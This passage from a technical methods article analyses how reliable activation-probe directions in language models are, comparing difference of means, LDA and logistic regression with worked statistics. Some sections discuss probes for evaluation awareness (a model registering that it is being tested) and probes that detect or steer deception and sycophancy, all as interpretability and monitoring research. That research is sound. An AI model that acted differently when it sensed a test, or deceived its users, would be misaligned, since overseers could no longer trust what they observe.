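Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to these figures gives a reliability, with all fifteen topics, of 0.93 for English in Gemma 4 E4B and 0.18 for Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B. In E2B, a reliability of 0.80 would take about 5 topics for English and about 270 for Yoruba. The Yoruba estimate is very rough, because the 95% interval for its split-half r, from a jackknife over topics, runs from −0.10 to 0.30. Even if r were 0.30, Yoruba would need about 70 topics.

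Agreement fell as the number of tokens per word rose. The tokenizers split English words into 1.1 tokens on average, Hausa words into 1.8 to 2.0 and Yoruba words into 2.6 to 2.9. Said and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other. They tested only three languages, which also differ in how much text the models saw in training and in many other ways. Testing four models on the same languages does not enlarge the sample of languages.

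### Accurate classifiers from unreliable directions

For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, the classifier was right 63% of the time, although agreement was only 0.10. These figures are for vectors from different estimators, but the gap also appears with a single estimator. Scherbakov and colleagues' eight-story directions had a median AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories, but two such directions had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47.

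The weak layer of the two-layer example shows how this is possible. Two half-sample directions have an expected cosine of 0.38 with each other, but each has an expected cosine of √0.38 = 0.62 with the target. The class means are 10 standard deviations apart along the target, so they are about 6.2 standard deviations apart along either estimate. A threshold halfway between them would classify 99.9% of inputs correctly. The error in an estimate is longer than the target, but it is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, so the classes still overlap very little along the estimate.

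This calculation assumes equal noise in every coordinate. In real data, separate groups of topics may also contain different cues to sentiment, so classifiers trained on them succeed with different directions. Said and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results but did not test it. Either way, good classification is not evidence that a direction is reliable enough to compare with another.

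### The sampling unit decides what counts as error

The same data can give different values of r, depending on what the researcher splits. Suppose there are 25 topics with four pairs each. The difference within a pair is the sum of the target u, a deviation shared by the topic's four pairs, and a deviation specific to the pair. Let |u|² be 1, and let the topic and pair deviations have expected squared lengths of 10 and 40. In the mean over all 100 pairs, each kind of deviation contributes an expected squared length of 0.4 (10/25 for topics and 40/100 for pairs).

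If the researcher puts each topic entirely in one half, both kinds of deviation count as error, so T is 0.8. The expected r is 1/(1 + 1.6) = 0.38, and R is 0.56. If the researcher instead puts two pairs from every topic in each half, the topic deviations are the same in both halves and become part of the target, whose squared length is now 1.4. T is then 0.4, the expected r is 1.4/(1.4 + 0.8) = 0.64, and R is 0.78.

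Both calculations are correct. If we took a second sample of messages on the same 25 topics, its direction would have an expected cosine of 0.78 with the original direction. With 25 new topics, the expected cosine would be 0.56. Psychologists have the same choice when they measure the reliability of a questionnaire. In a study described by Personality Project, four mood scales had an average reliability of 0.84 across the questions in one sitting, but 0.50 when the same people answered again half an hour later.

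Noël (2026) found a much larger gap in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a study of evaluation awareness, which is a model's internal representation of being tested. The usual direction for this concept is the mean activation on prompts that announce a test minus the mean on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind. For example, one test framing describes a monitored trial with supervisors watching, and one ordinary framing describes a private chat. Pairing every test framing with every ordinary one gave 36 combinations, which Noël calls wrappers. Each wrapper contained the same task texts.

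Across ten models, two directions computed from separate halves of the task texts had an average cosine of 0.9995 when they used the same wrapper, while two directions from different wrappers had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. The results were similar when Noël used the last token's activation instead of the average over tokens, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.35.

The figure of 0.9995 follows largely from the design. Each task text appears in both classes, so it mostly cancels in the subtraction, and the wrapper is the same for every task. Very little can therefore vary between halves, and even a single task text gives a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the full-set direction. Noël repeated the measurement on another researcher's prompts for the same concept, whose wording varies from item to item. With those prompts, the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14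 with the full-set direction, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.93 with each other.

The average of 0.37 also depends on the design, because some pairs of the 36 wrappers share a framing. Noël attributes 27% of the variation in directions to a component common to all wrappers, 40% to the test framing and 32% to the ordinary framing, so two wrappers that share neither framing would have an expected cosine of about 0.27. Including the pairs that share one framing raises the average to 0.375, which matches the reported value.

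More task texts would not raise the cosine between wrappers, because the estimates already contain almost no error from the choice of texts. More framings would make the averaged direction more reliable. If the framings were a random sample of possible wordings, the Spearman–Brown formula with r = 0.27 would give a reliability of about 0.69 for a direction averaged over all 36 wrappers. The average counts as six independent wrappers rather than 36 because it contains only six framings of each kind. A reliability of 0.95 would take about 50 framings of each kind. Noël chose the framings deliberately, so these numbers are only a guide.

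The choice of wrapper also affected conclusions about the models. Noël scored how well each direction separated test questions from real user requests in four sizes of Qwen2.5. The score rose with model size for 21 wrappers and fell for 15. When Noël split the scoring items in half, the 36 trends from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other, or 0.87 after the Spearman–Brown correction. Each wrapper thus gave a fairly repeatable trend, so a researcher who used only one could have split the items many times without discovering that other wrappers gave the opposite trend.

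In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, two language models each wrote half of the stories. Directions computed from random halves of 500 stories per class had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995. When the stories were instead split by model, with the same number of stories in each half, the cosine was about 0.87. The direction from either model's stories still classified the other model's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993.

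Biologists face the same problem with genetic screens, in which a molecule called a guide directs an edit to a chosen gene. Raju (2026), in *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses*, compared the average response in random halves of the edited cells and treated the result only as a check on sampling precision. Comparing different guides for the same gene is a stronger test, because all the cells edited with one guide share that guide's quirks. Reliability can also depend on when the data in each half were recorded. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, found that split-half reliability in recordings from mouse brains was higher when each half mixed early and late trials than when one half held the early trials and the other the late ones.

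For a claim about a concept in general, the sampling unit should be the broadest source of variation the claim is meant to cover, often a template, a writer or a framing. If a dataset contains only one template, writer or framing, as Marks and Tegmark's city statements do, the claim applies only to prompts of that kind.

### Reproducible directions can track the wrong property

Any feature that separates the classes throughout the sample is part of the target, whether or not it belongs to the concept. It appears in both halves and raises r.

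Said and colleagues found an example when they checked for the influence of message length. They averaged the two activations in each pair, then computed a length direction by subtracting the mean for pairs with shorter messages from the mean for pairs with longer ones. With activations averaged over all tokens, layer 2 of AfroLlama had the highest agreement for Yoruba on the selection topics, 0.943. The absolute cosine between its sentiment direction and the length direction was 0.997. A difference in average length between pleased and annoyed messages could produce this result, and more messages with the same imbalance would have made the sentiment direction more reproducible.

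Said and colleagues excluded layers where this overlap was 0.15 or more, which left no usable layer for that model, language and averaging method. Using other limits between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any was, in 8 of the 24 combinations they tested. The check covers only length, so a direction that passes it may still track another difference between the classes, such as punctuation or one writer's favorite word.

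A reliable direction can also combine two concepts. The Personality Project chapter describes a ten-question scale in which half the questions measure agreeableness and half measure conscientiousness, two traits that psychologists normally treat as separate. The scale still has a reliability of 0.72 by the most common measure. If half the prompts in a truth dataset concern factual accuracy and half concern sincerity, every random half will contain both kinds, and the halves may give nearly the same direction, which lies between the two concepts.

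Classification accuracy does not rule out these problems. Noël built control directions from published prompts for evaluation awareness by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference, which removes information about the concept. On average, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published separation scores, using the best score across all layers. Simple word counts separated the two classes in the test set almost perfectly, so a direction could score well there by responding to the format of the prompts. Researchers need other evidence that a direction represents the concept, such as tests on prompts where suspected alternatives, such as prompt format, no longer vary with the concept.

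### Choosing a layer by its agreement

Researchers who compute r at every layer often report the layer where it is highest. If they use the same data to choose the layer and to compute the r they report, that value will usually be too high. The measured r at each layer is the true value plus an error, and the layer with the highest measured value tends to be one where the error is positive.

Suppose that 30 layers all have a true agreement of 0.40 and that each measurement has a standard error of 0.09, roughly what Said and colleagues' interval implies for Yoruba in Gemma 4 E4B. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 30 values would average about 0.58. But neighboring layers share much of their error because their activations are similar. If the 30 layers were equivalent to six independent ones, the highest value would average about 0.51. Using more random splits would not remove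 the upward bias from picking the highest value, because all the splits use the same prompts.

Said and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the layer on 10 topics and measuring r on the other 15. The choice is still noisy, but chance variation in the first set of topics does not carry over to the second. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, the 20 allocations of topics led to 5 different layers. For Yoruba in the same model, the 18 allocations with a usable layer led to 12. When r is this low, the position of the best layer is weak evidence of where the model represents the concept.

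The same bias affects other choices researchers make after seeing the results. Noël originally recommended leaving out the first and last layers when scoring directions, because this seemed to make comparisons between models more reliable. On wrappers that had not been used to choose this rule, the estimated change in reliability ranged from −0.28 to +0.24, and Noël withdrew the recommendation.

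## Why difference of means, LDA and logistic regression give different directions

The choice of estimator affects the direction even without sampling noise. Suppose there are unlimited prompts, so that every estimate equals its target, and let δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference between the class means.

### Two targets

The difference of means estimates δ, and LDA estimates Σ⁻¹δ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks δ along axes where activations vary widely within a class and stretches it along axes where they vary little.

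Suppose two coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances of 1 and 9, and the class means differ by 1 in each coordinate. The difference of means is δ = (1, 1), and the LDA direction is Σ⁻¹δ = (1, 1/9). The cosine between them is 0.78, an angle of 39°. LDA gives the second coordinate less weight because the same difference in means separates the classes less when the variance is larger. The classes are 0.63 standard deviations apart along δ and 1.05 apart along Σ⁻¹δ. If the classes are Gaussian, a threshold halfway between their means classifies 62% of inputs correctly along δ and 70% along Σ⁻¹δ.

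Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Vector Tuning and Asymptotic Analysis of Binary Linear Classifiers*, point out that the LDA direction, Σ⁻¹δ, gives the lowest error rate of any linear score when the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. It also maximizes the separation of the class means relative to the scatter within classes, and a least-squares fit to the labels gives the same direction.

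Logistic regression models the log-odds of the positive class as w·x + b. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the quadratic terms in the true log-odds cancel, which leaves δᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. An unpenalized fit to unlimited data therefore gives w = Σ⁻¹δ. Marks and Tegmark state their theorem for weights of length 1, but fixing the length acts like a penalty and can change the direction, so the result requires an unconstrained fit. If the classes have different covariances, the true log-odds are not linear in x, and logistic regression and LDA generally converge to different directions as the data grows.

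### How different the targets can be

The cosine between δ and Σ⁻¹δ is never negative, and Kantorovich's inequality gives a lower bound. If s is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along any axis,

cos(δ, Σ⁻¹δ) ≥ 2√s / (1 + s).

For variances of 1 and 9, the bound is 0.6. The cosine reaches it when δ = (1, 3), which means each coordinate separates the classes by one standard deviation. The bound falls to 0.20 when the ratio of the variances is 100, and to 0.02 when it is 10,000. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a bound that low rules out almost nothing.

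The actual cosine depends on how δ is spread over the principal axes of Σ, the perpendicular axes along which activations vary without correlation. With v for the variance along an axis,

cos(δ, Σ⁻¹δ) = mean(1/v) / √mean(1/v²),

where both means weight each axis by its share of δ's squared length. If δ lies along a single principal axis, the cosine is 1 however large s is. But suppose 99% of δ's squared length lies along an axis with a variance of 1, and the other 1% along an axis with a variance of 0.01. The cosine is then only 0.20, because dividing by 0.01 makes the small component about ten times as long as the large one.

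### Filters and patterns

The LDA direction, Σ⁻¹δ, is a filter, a set of weights for computing a score that separates the classes. The difference of means, δ, is a pattern, because it shows how the average activation changes with the concept. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in a 2014 paper on brain imaging, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applies it to language models.

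For example, the first of two coordinates might contain both the concept and a distractor, such as message length, while the second contains only the distractor. The class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so δ = (1, 0). If each coordinate has a within-class variance of 1.1 and their covariance is 1, the LDA direction is parallel to (1.1, −1). It has a large weight on the second coordinate even though the concept does not affect that coordinate. Subtracting the second coordinate removes most of the distractor from the first, which raises the separation between the classes from 0.95 to 2.29 standard deviations.

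Multiplying by Σ turns the filter into the pattern. In the example, Σ times (1.1, −1) is (0.21, 0), which is parallel to δ. Haufe's formula uses the total covariance of the activations, which is Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ when a fraction π of the prompts is positive. For a weight vector w, the extra term adds π(1 − π)(δ·w)δ to the result. The LDA direction still becomes a multiple of δ, as Sadeghi and Becker show, but the extra term pulls the result for any other w towards δ. A high cosine between δ and a logistic-regression direction converted in this way is therefore partly due to the formula. Using the within-class covariance Σ avoids this.

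The distinction affects comparisons between layers. Suppose the example describes layer 10, and at layer 20 the distractor enters the second coordinate with the opposite sign, so the covariance is −1. The pattern is still (1, 0), so the two differences of means have a cosine of 1. But the filters are parallel to (1.1, −1) at layer 10 and (1.1, 1) at layer 20, so the two LDA directions have a cosine of only 0.10. If instead the filter were (1, 0) at both layers, the patterns would be (1.1, 1) and (1.1, −1), and only the difference of means would change direction.

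Marks and Tegmark also relate the two vectors through whitening, which multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2). This makes the within-class variance equal in every direction, so the filter and the pattern coincide. But each layer has its own Σ, so whitening two layers separately applies a different matrix to each. The cosine between their concept directions then depends on those matrices as well as on the concept.

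### How a penalty moves the target

Ridge LDA adds a constant α to the variance along every axis before inverting the covariance matrix:

w = (Σ + αI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix. When α is far below every variance, w is close to Σ⁻¹δ. When α is far above them, the differences between variances hardly matter and w is close to a multiple of δ. With variances of 1 and 9 and δ = (1, 1), the cosine between w and δ rises from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.93 at α = 5 and 0.997 at α = 50. Niyazi and colleagues use a different path between the same two endpoints. They split the LDA direction into a part along δ and a part perpendicular to it, then rescale the perpendicular part.

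A penalized logistic regression follows the ridge path if the classes are Gaussian with one covariance. Setting the derivative of the penalized loss to zero gives

w ∝ (Σ + (2λ/B)I)⁻¹δ,

where B is the average of p(1 − p) over prompts and p is the fitted probability that a prompt is positive. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, a penalty of λ corresponds to an α of at least 8λ.

As the penalty grows, the direction from logistic regression approaches the difference of means δ, even if the classes are not Gaussian. With balanced classes and weights near zero, the unpenalized loss has slope −δ/4 and the penalty has slope 2λw, so they cancel when w = δ/(8λ). Unbalanced classes give the same limit if the fit includes an unpenalized offset b. If the fit has no offset and the activations are not centered, the limit for unbalanced classes also contains a multiple of the overall mean activation.

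The same penalty setting can have different effects at different sample sizes because some software sums the loss over prompts instead of averaging it. With a summed loss, the penalty is a hundred times weaker, relative to the data, for a fit to 10,000 prompts than for a fit to 100. Two directions fitted with the same code and setting to samples of different sizes may therefore have different targets.

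### One penalty at layers of different scale

Suppose the activations at layer 20 are exactly ten times those at layer 10. All variances are then 100 times as large, while the difference of means δ is ten times as long and points the same way. Both δ and the unpenalized LDA direction therefore have a cosine of 1 between the layers. With a fixed penalty, however, fitting ridge LDA or logistic regression at layer 20 gives exactly the same direction as fitting it at layer 10 with a penalty 100 times weaker.

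The table shows the effect on ridge LDA when the variances at layer 10 are 1 and 9 and δ is (1, 1).

| α | Cosine with δ, layer 10 | Cosine with δ, layer 20 | Cosine between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The cosine between layers is lowest at intermediate penalties, where the fit is close to the difference of means at layer 10 and close to the LDA direction at layer 20. The more these two directions differ, the lower the cosine can go. In the earlier example with 1% of δ's squared length along a low-variance axis, a tenfold change of scale with α = 1 lowers the cosine between layers to 0.38, and refitting on new prompts would reproduce this low cosine every time.

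Scale varies even more between models. Sadeghi and Becker studied one layer, at about 44% of the depth, in each of three models. Activation length was about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The average within-class variance per coordinate, which they call τ, was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. They therefore set the ridge penalty as a multiple of τ.

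The same approach works across layers. For logistic regression, one can divide all activations at a layer by √τ before fitting. This changes only their overall scale, so the target stays the same. It only partly solves the problem, because a few coordinates with very large variances can dominate τ. If such coordinates appear only at layer 20, the same multiple of τ penalizes the remaining coordinates more heavily there than at layer 10.

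### Standardizing the features

Researchers often standardize activations before fitting a logistic regression, by centering each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation. This removes differences in overall scale between layers, but it also changes the direction that a heavily penalized fit approaches. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the coordinates' variances. In standardized coordinates, the difference of means is D^(−1/2)δ, and the fit approaches that direction. Converting the weights back to the original coordinates divides by the standard deviations again, which gives D⁻¹δ. A researcher who forgets this conversion computes cosine similarities with D^(−1/2)δ instead.

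When the coordinates are uncorrelated, D⁻¹δ is the LDA direction, so a heavy penalty gives the filter instead of the pattern. When they are correlated, δ, D⁻¹δ and the LDA direction all differ. For variances of 1 and 9, a correlation of 0.5 and δ = (1, 1), the cosine with δ is 0.66 for the LDA direction, 0.78 for D⁻¹δ and 0.89 for the unconverted weights. Standard software computes D from all the prompts together, so its variances include the difference between the classes, which changes these values slightly.

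Standardizing the activations makes the cosine between two directions depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream changes the variance of each coordinate, so it can change the cosine between two directions fitted to standardized activations. Without standardizing, the rotation does not change the cosine between two differences of means, two LDA directions or two ridge LDA directions.

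### Cosines measured in language models

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far the targets diverge in practice. They estimated truthfulness directions from 2,944 labeled answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment directions from 1,000 Yelp reviews. They used only last-token activations. For each model and concept, they computed the difference of means direction and 13 ridge LDA directions, with penalties from 0.001τ to 1,000τ.

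The directions that classified best had penalties close to α = τ. Across the three models and two concepts, the direction at α = τ had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, an angle of 63° to 76°. Both directions are estimates, so sampling error also affects these cosines. The samples had fewer texts than the activations had coordinates, so the estimated covariance matrix could not be inverted. With such a sample, the direction does not approach Σ⁻¹δ as the penalty goes to zero. It approaches the component of the estimated δ that lies in the directions where the sample has no variation within classes.

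The two ends of the path also differed greatly in how well they classified texts. On held-out texts, the best ridge directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the differences of means had 0.60 to 0.89. Gemma's differences of means had the lowest values, 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker infer that most of the length of Gemma's sentiment difference lies along directions that do not carry the concept.

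The choice of estimator can also change a comparison between two models' representations. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between models' activations on neutral text, used them to carry the sentiment directions of Llama and Qwen into Gemma, and compared the results with Gemma's own direction. With difference of means, the cosines were −0.17 for Llama and −0.02 for Qwen. With ridge, they were positive, starting at 0.20 and rising to 0.50 for Llama (at 32τ) and 0.64 for Qwen (at 100τ). A researcher could conclude from the same activations that Gemma's sentiment direction is unrelated to the others or moderately similar to them. The maps explained less than half the variance on the sentiment texts, so errors in the maps may also have lowered these cosines.

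### Choosing an estimator

Since δ describes how activations change with the concept, it might be the better direction for steering. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding truth directions to a model's activations on false statements and subtracting them on true ones. An effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled actual true statements, or the reverse when the direction was subtracted. They trained the directions on statements about cities and tested them on translations of Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means had effects of 0.77 on false statements and 0.90 on true ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.19 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap almost disappeared, with effects of 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means and 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression.

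Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern along the ridge path. They scaled each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for classifying were. At α = τ, the truthfulness direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

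Sadeghi and Becker compared these results with a simple prediction, which assumes that only the part of a direction along δ affects behavior. The directions at α = τ disturbed unrelated text less, so they could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Given this extra strength and their low cosines, the predicted effect is 33% to 63%. For sentiment, the measured effect was higher, at 76% to 100%. But it fell to between 22% and 54% when the directions were estimated from the same prompts that were steered, so much of the discrepancy came from using different texts.

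*CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports a larger advantage for the difference of means in making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Its score combines whether the model used the right language and whether it answered the question. Averaged over 32 languages, the score was 84.5 out of 100 for the difference of means, 48.6 for a trained linear classifier and 23.6 for LDA. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the estimator, because the difference of means used 10 million tokens per language and LDA used 100,000. The LDA scores ranged from 0 for German to 87.6 for Chinese.

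In theory, LDA or logistic regression should classify better than the difference of means, but their advantage can disappear on new kinds of data. Bajwa and Poesio (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026) compared the difference of means with a penalized logistic regression on standardized activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), then tested them on data from other sources or subjects. The table gives the AUROC on those tests.

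| Behavior | Average over tokens, difference of means | Average over tokens, logistic | Last token, difference of means | Last token, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.679 | 0.722 | 0.696 | 0.571 |
| High stakes | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Sycophancy | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 |

Bajwa and Poesio conclude that for deception and high stakes, logistic regression is better at detection and the difference of means is better at steering, and that the reverse is true for sycophancy. Their detection results depend at least as much on which tokens they used as on the behavior. Logistic regression was ahead for all three behaviors when they averaged over tokens, and for none when they used the last token. A filter relies on the correlations in its training data, so if those correlations change, the weights that removed a distractor can add it instead.

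They did not steer with last-token directions. The best steering direction for sycophancy came from a logistic regression that learned which tokens to use. They suggest that averaging over tokens diluted the other directions, because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in the final answer. They also measured steering mainly by how the model judged a transcript, and on the new deception and high-stakes data, steering changed the model's generated text little.

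The difference of means, δ, is useful for comparing layers because each layer's contribution adds to it directly, so a change in δ has a definite source. It also has no penalty to set. However, as Gemma illustrates, a class difference along high-variance axes can dominate δ even though those axes do little to separate the classes. LDA gives such axes little weight, but its direction can change between layers because a distractor changed, even if δ stayed the same. Logistic regression shares this problem, and with a penalty its target also depends on the scale of the activations. Computing the cosine between layers for both δ and a ridge LDA direction, with α at the same multiple of τ, helps to show whether the pattern, the filter or both have changed.

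## Sampling noise in logistic-regression and LDA directions

LDA and logistic regression usually give noisier directions than the difference of means on the same prompts. In 4,096 dimensions, the difference of means requires estimating 4,096 numbers. LDA also requires estimating the within-class covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Logistic regression doesn't use that matrix, but its fit depends mostly on prompts near the boundary between the classes, and a sample may contain few of them.

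### The cost of inverting a sample covariance

Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class and each has a within-class variance of 1. Then Σ is the identity matrix, and the LDA target is the difference of means δ. Suppose also that the researcher knows δ exactly, so the only error comes from the sample covariance matrix S, computed from N prompts in total. The estimated direction is then S⁻¹δ.

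A sample covariance S is too large along some axes and too small along others. If the true variance is 1 along every axis, the variances along the principal axes of S range from about (1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))², where d is the number of coordinates and N the number of samples. For d = 4,096 and N = 10,000, the range is 0.13 to 2.69. Inverting S changes the range to 0.37 to 7.7, so the estimate gives far too much weight to axes along which the sample happened to vary little.

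For Gaussian activations with large d and N, the component of S⁻¹δ along δ is about |δ|/(1 − d/N), and the squared length of S⁻¹δ is about |δ|²/(1 − d/N)³. Dividing the component by the length gives

cos(S⁻¹δ, δ) ≈ √(1 − d/N).

*Discriminant analysis in small and large dimensions* (2017) derives the factor 1/(1 − d/N) for any covariance matrix. In this example, the factor makes the average estimate 1.69 times its correct length. This does not affect the cosine, but scatter around that average lowers it.

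*On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) derives the same square root from classification errors. It proves that replacing the true covariance with the sample covariance multiplies the effective separation between the classes by √(1 − d/N). When Σ is the identity, the separation along any direction is the full separation times that direction's cosine with δ, so this factor is the cosine between the estimated LDA direction and δ.

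In the example, the cosine with the target is √0.59 = 0.77. Estimates from two independent samples scatter evenly around δ, so the expected cosine between them is 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59. This is the reliability, 1 − d/N. Errors in the class means lower it further:

R_LDA ≈ R_means · (1 − d/N),

where R_means is the reliability of the difference of means.

At the weak layer of the two-layer example, where δ has length 10, 5,000 prompts per class give a reliability of 0.98 for the difference of means and 0.58 for LDA. At the stronger layer, where δ has length 30, the reliabilities are 0.998 and 0.59. A longer δ reduces the effect of errors in the class means, but not the error from estimating the covariance. An LDA reliability of 0.95 therefore takes at least d/0.05, or about 82,000 prompts in total, at either layer. The difference of means needs about 3,100 in total at the weak layer.

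With fewer prompts than coordinates, S has no inverse, so some implementations use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every axis along which the sample does not vary. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) shows that the expected cosine with the target is then at most √(N/d). With 100 prompts per class in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, this limit is 0.22, even if the researcher knows δ exactly.

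### Low-variance coordinates

When variances differ between axes, √(1 − d/N) still describes the loss of class separation, but it no longer equals the cosine. The errors in the LDA weights have a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, so they are largest along the axes where activations vary least. If δ is known, the reliability is approximately

R = 1 / (1 + q · tr(Σ⁻¹)/(N − d)), where q = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ / δᵀΣ⁻²δ.

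Suppose that half of the 4,096 coordinates have a variance of 1 and the other half have a variance of 0.01, and that the classes differ only in the high-variance half. With 10,000 prompts, the reliability is 0.03, but the separation between the classes along the estimated direction is 77% of the best possible. Errors in the low-variance coordinates make the weight vector much longer, but they hardly change any prompt's score because activations barely vary there. An LDA classifier can therefore be accurate even when another sample would give almost perpendicular weights.

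Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, prove a related result for classifiers that penalize large scores instead of large weights. With a quadratic loss, such a classifier gives the LDA direction of the sample. When the sample has more prompts than coordinates, rescaling the noise perpendicular to the true class difference does not change the classifier's accuracy, but its cosine with the true difference falls as that noise shrinks.

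### Why the Spearman–Brown formula can fail

The Spearman–Brown formula, R = 2r/(1 + r), assumes that halving the sample doubles the squared error relative to the squared length of the target. For LDA with equal variances and accurate class means, this ratio is d/(N − d). It is 0.69 for 10,000 prompts and 4.53 for 5,000, so halving the sample multiplies it by more than six. The half-sample is close to the size at which S is no longer invertible, and the smallest variance in S is about 0.009, compared with 0.13 in the full sample.

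If 10,000 prompts are split into two halves of 5,000, the expected cosine between the halves' directions is 1 − 4,096/5,000 = 0.18. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to this value gives a full-sample reliability of 0.31, but the correct value is 0.59. A researcher who used 0.31 as the noise ceiling would attribute far too much of a low cosine to sampling error.

In this special case r = 1 − 2d/N, so the correct conversion is R = (1 + r)/2. This conversion does not apply in general, because it depends on equal variances and accurate class means. Said and colleagues use the Spearman–Brown formula in their reference values for cosines between text sources, but caution that the relationship it assumes is not established for their activations.

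The formula can also overestimate reliability. For LDA with a pseudo-inverse, under the same assumptions, the reliability below N = d is approximately (N/d)(1 − N/d). With 4,096 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the halves have an expected cosine of 0.25, from which the formula gives a full-sample reliability of 0.40. Doubling the data from a half to the full sample actually lowers the true reliability to nearly zero, because some of the sample variances that LDA inverts are then close to zero.

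A researcher with enough data can test the formula before relying on it. With 20,000 prompts, estimates from separate quarters would have a cosine of 0.18, from which the formula predicts 0.31 for estimates from separate halves. The actual cosine between the halves would be 0.59. From that value, the formula would give 0.74 for the full 20,000, where the true value is 0.80. The error shrinks as N increases further above d.

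### When logistic regression has no solution

A sample is linearly separable if some weights w and offset b put every positive prompt on one side of a boundary and every negative prompt on the other. In that case, doubling w and b keeps every prompt on the correct side and lowers its contribution to the logistic loss. The loss approaches zero as the weights keep growing but is never zero for finite weights, so unpenalized logistic regression has no solution.

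Small samples in high-dimensional spaces are nearly always linearly separable. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions are separable under any labels, unless they lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. For labels unrelated to the points, Beck and colleagues put the threshold for separability in high dimensions at a sample size of N = 2d, a classical result. A sample of up to roughly 8,200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions is therefore likely to be separable even if the activations carry no information about the concept.

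A real difference between the classes raises the threshold. At the weak layer of the two-layer example, the class means are ten standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between them misclassifies about 3 prompts in 10 million, so almost any sample a researcher could collect is separable.

Software still returns a vector in this situation because the optimizer stops after a finite number of steps. If gradient descent kept running, the direction of the weights would converge to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the greatest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest prompt. A penalized fit approaches the same direction as its penalty shrinks to zero. With little or no penalty, the reported direction can therefore depend on the stopping rule as well as the data.

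Only the prompts nearest the boundary determine the maximum-margin direction. If there are few of these, replacing one can change the direction noticeably. But if there are far fewer prompts than dimensions and the noise is equal in every dimension, nearly every prompt is equally near the boundary. Under these conditions, with 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the maximum-margin direction has a cosine of about 0.98 with the estimated difference of means, so it is hardly any noisier than that estimate. This result holds less well for real activations, because a small number of axes may carry most of the variance, and 200 prompts are not few compared with the number of those axes.

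### Logistic regression in high dimensions

With many times more prompts than dimensions, and classes that overlap, classical large-sample theory gives the noise of all three estimators. Let ρ be the separation in standard deviations, with equal variances and balanced classes. The squared error relative to the squared length of the target is then

- 4d/(Nρ²) for the difference of means,
- (4 + ρ²)d/(Nρ²) for LDA,
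- d/(BNρ²) for logistic regression.

B is again the average of p(1 − p) over prompts. It is 0.25 when the classes are identical and falls as they separate, because p(1 − p) is close to zero for prompts that the classifier labels confidently. At ρ = 3, B is 0.049. The relative squared error is then 3.25 times that of the difference of means for LDA, and about five times for logistic regression. A researcher would therefore need about five times as many prompts to estimate the logistic-regression direction as accurately as the difference of means.

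These formulas break down when N is comparable to d. Beck and colleagues mention work on this regime by Sur and Candès, who link an abrupt change in the behavior of logistic regression to whether a finite unpenalized solution exists. In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021) prove a general result for Gaussian classes with any covariances, as N and d grow together at a fixed ratio. In this limit, weights fitted with the usual squared penalty behave like a fixed vector plus Gaussian noise.

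Their theorem gives equations for two summary numbers, m and Q. m measures the inner product of the weights with a class mean, and Q measures the squared length of the weights, with each axis weighted by its variance. For two balanced classes with opposite means and equal variances, m/√Q is proportional to the cosine between the fitted weights and δ. The equations need a numerical solution, but they replace a simulation in thousands of dimensions.

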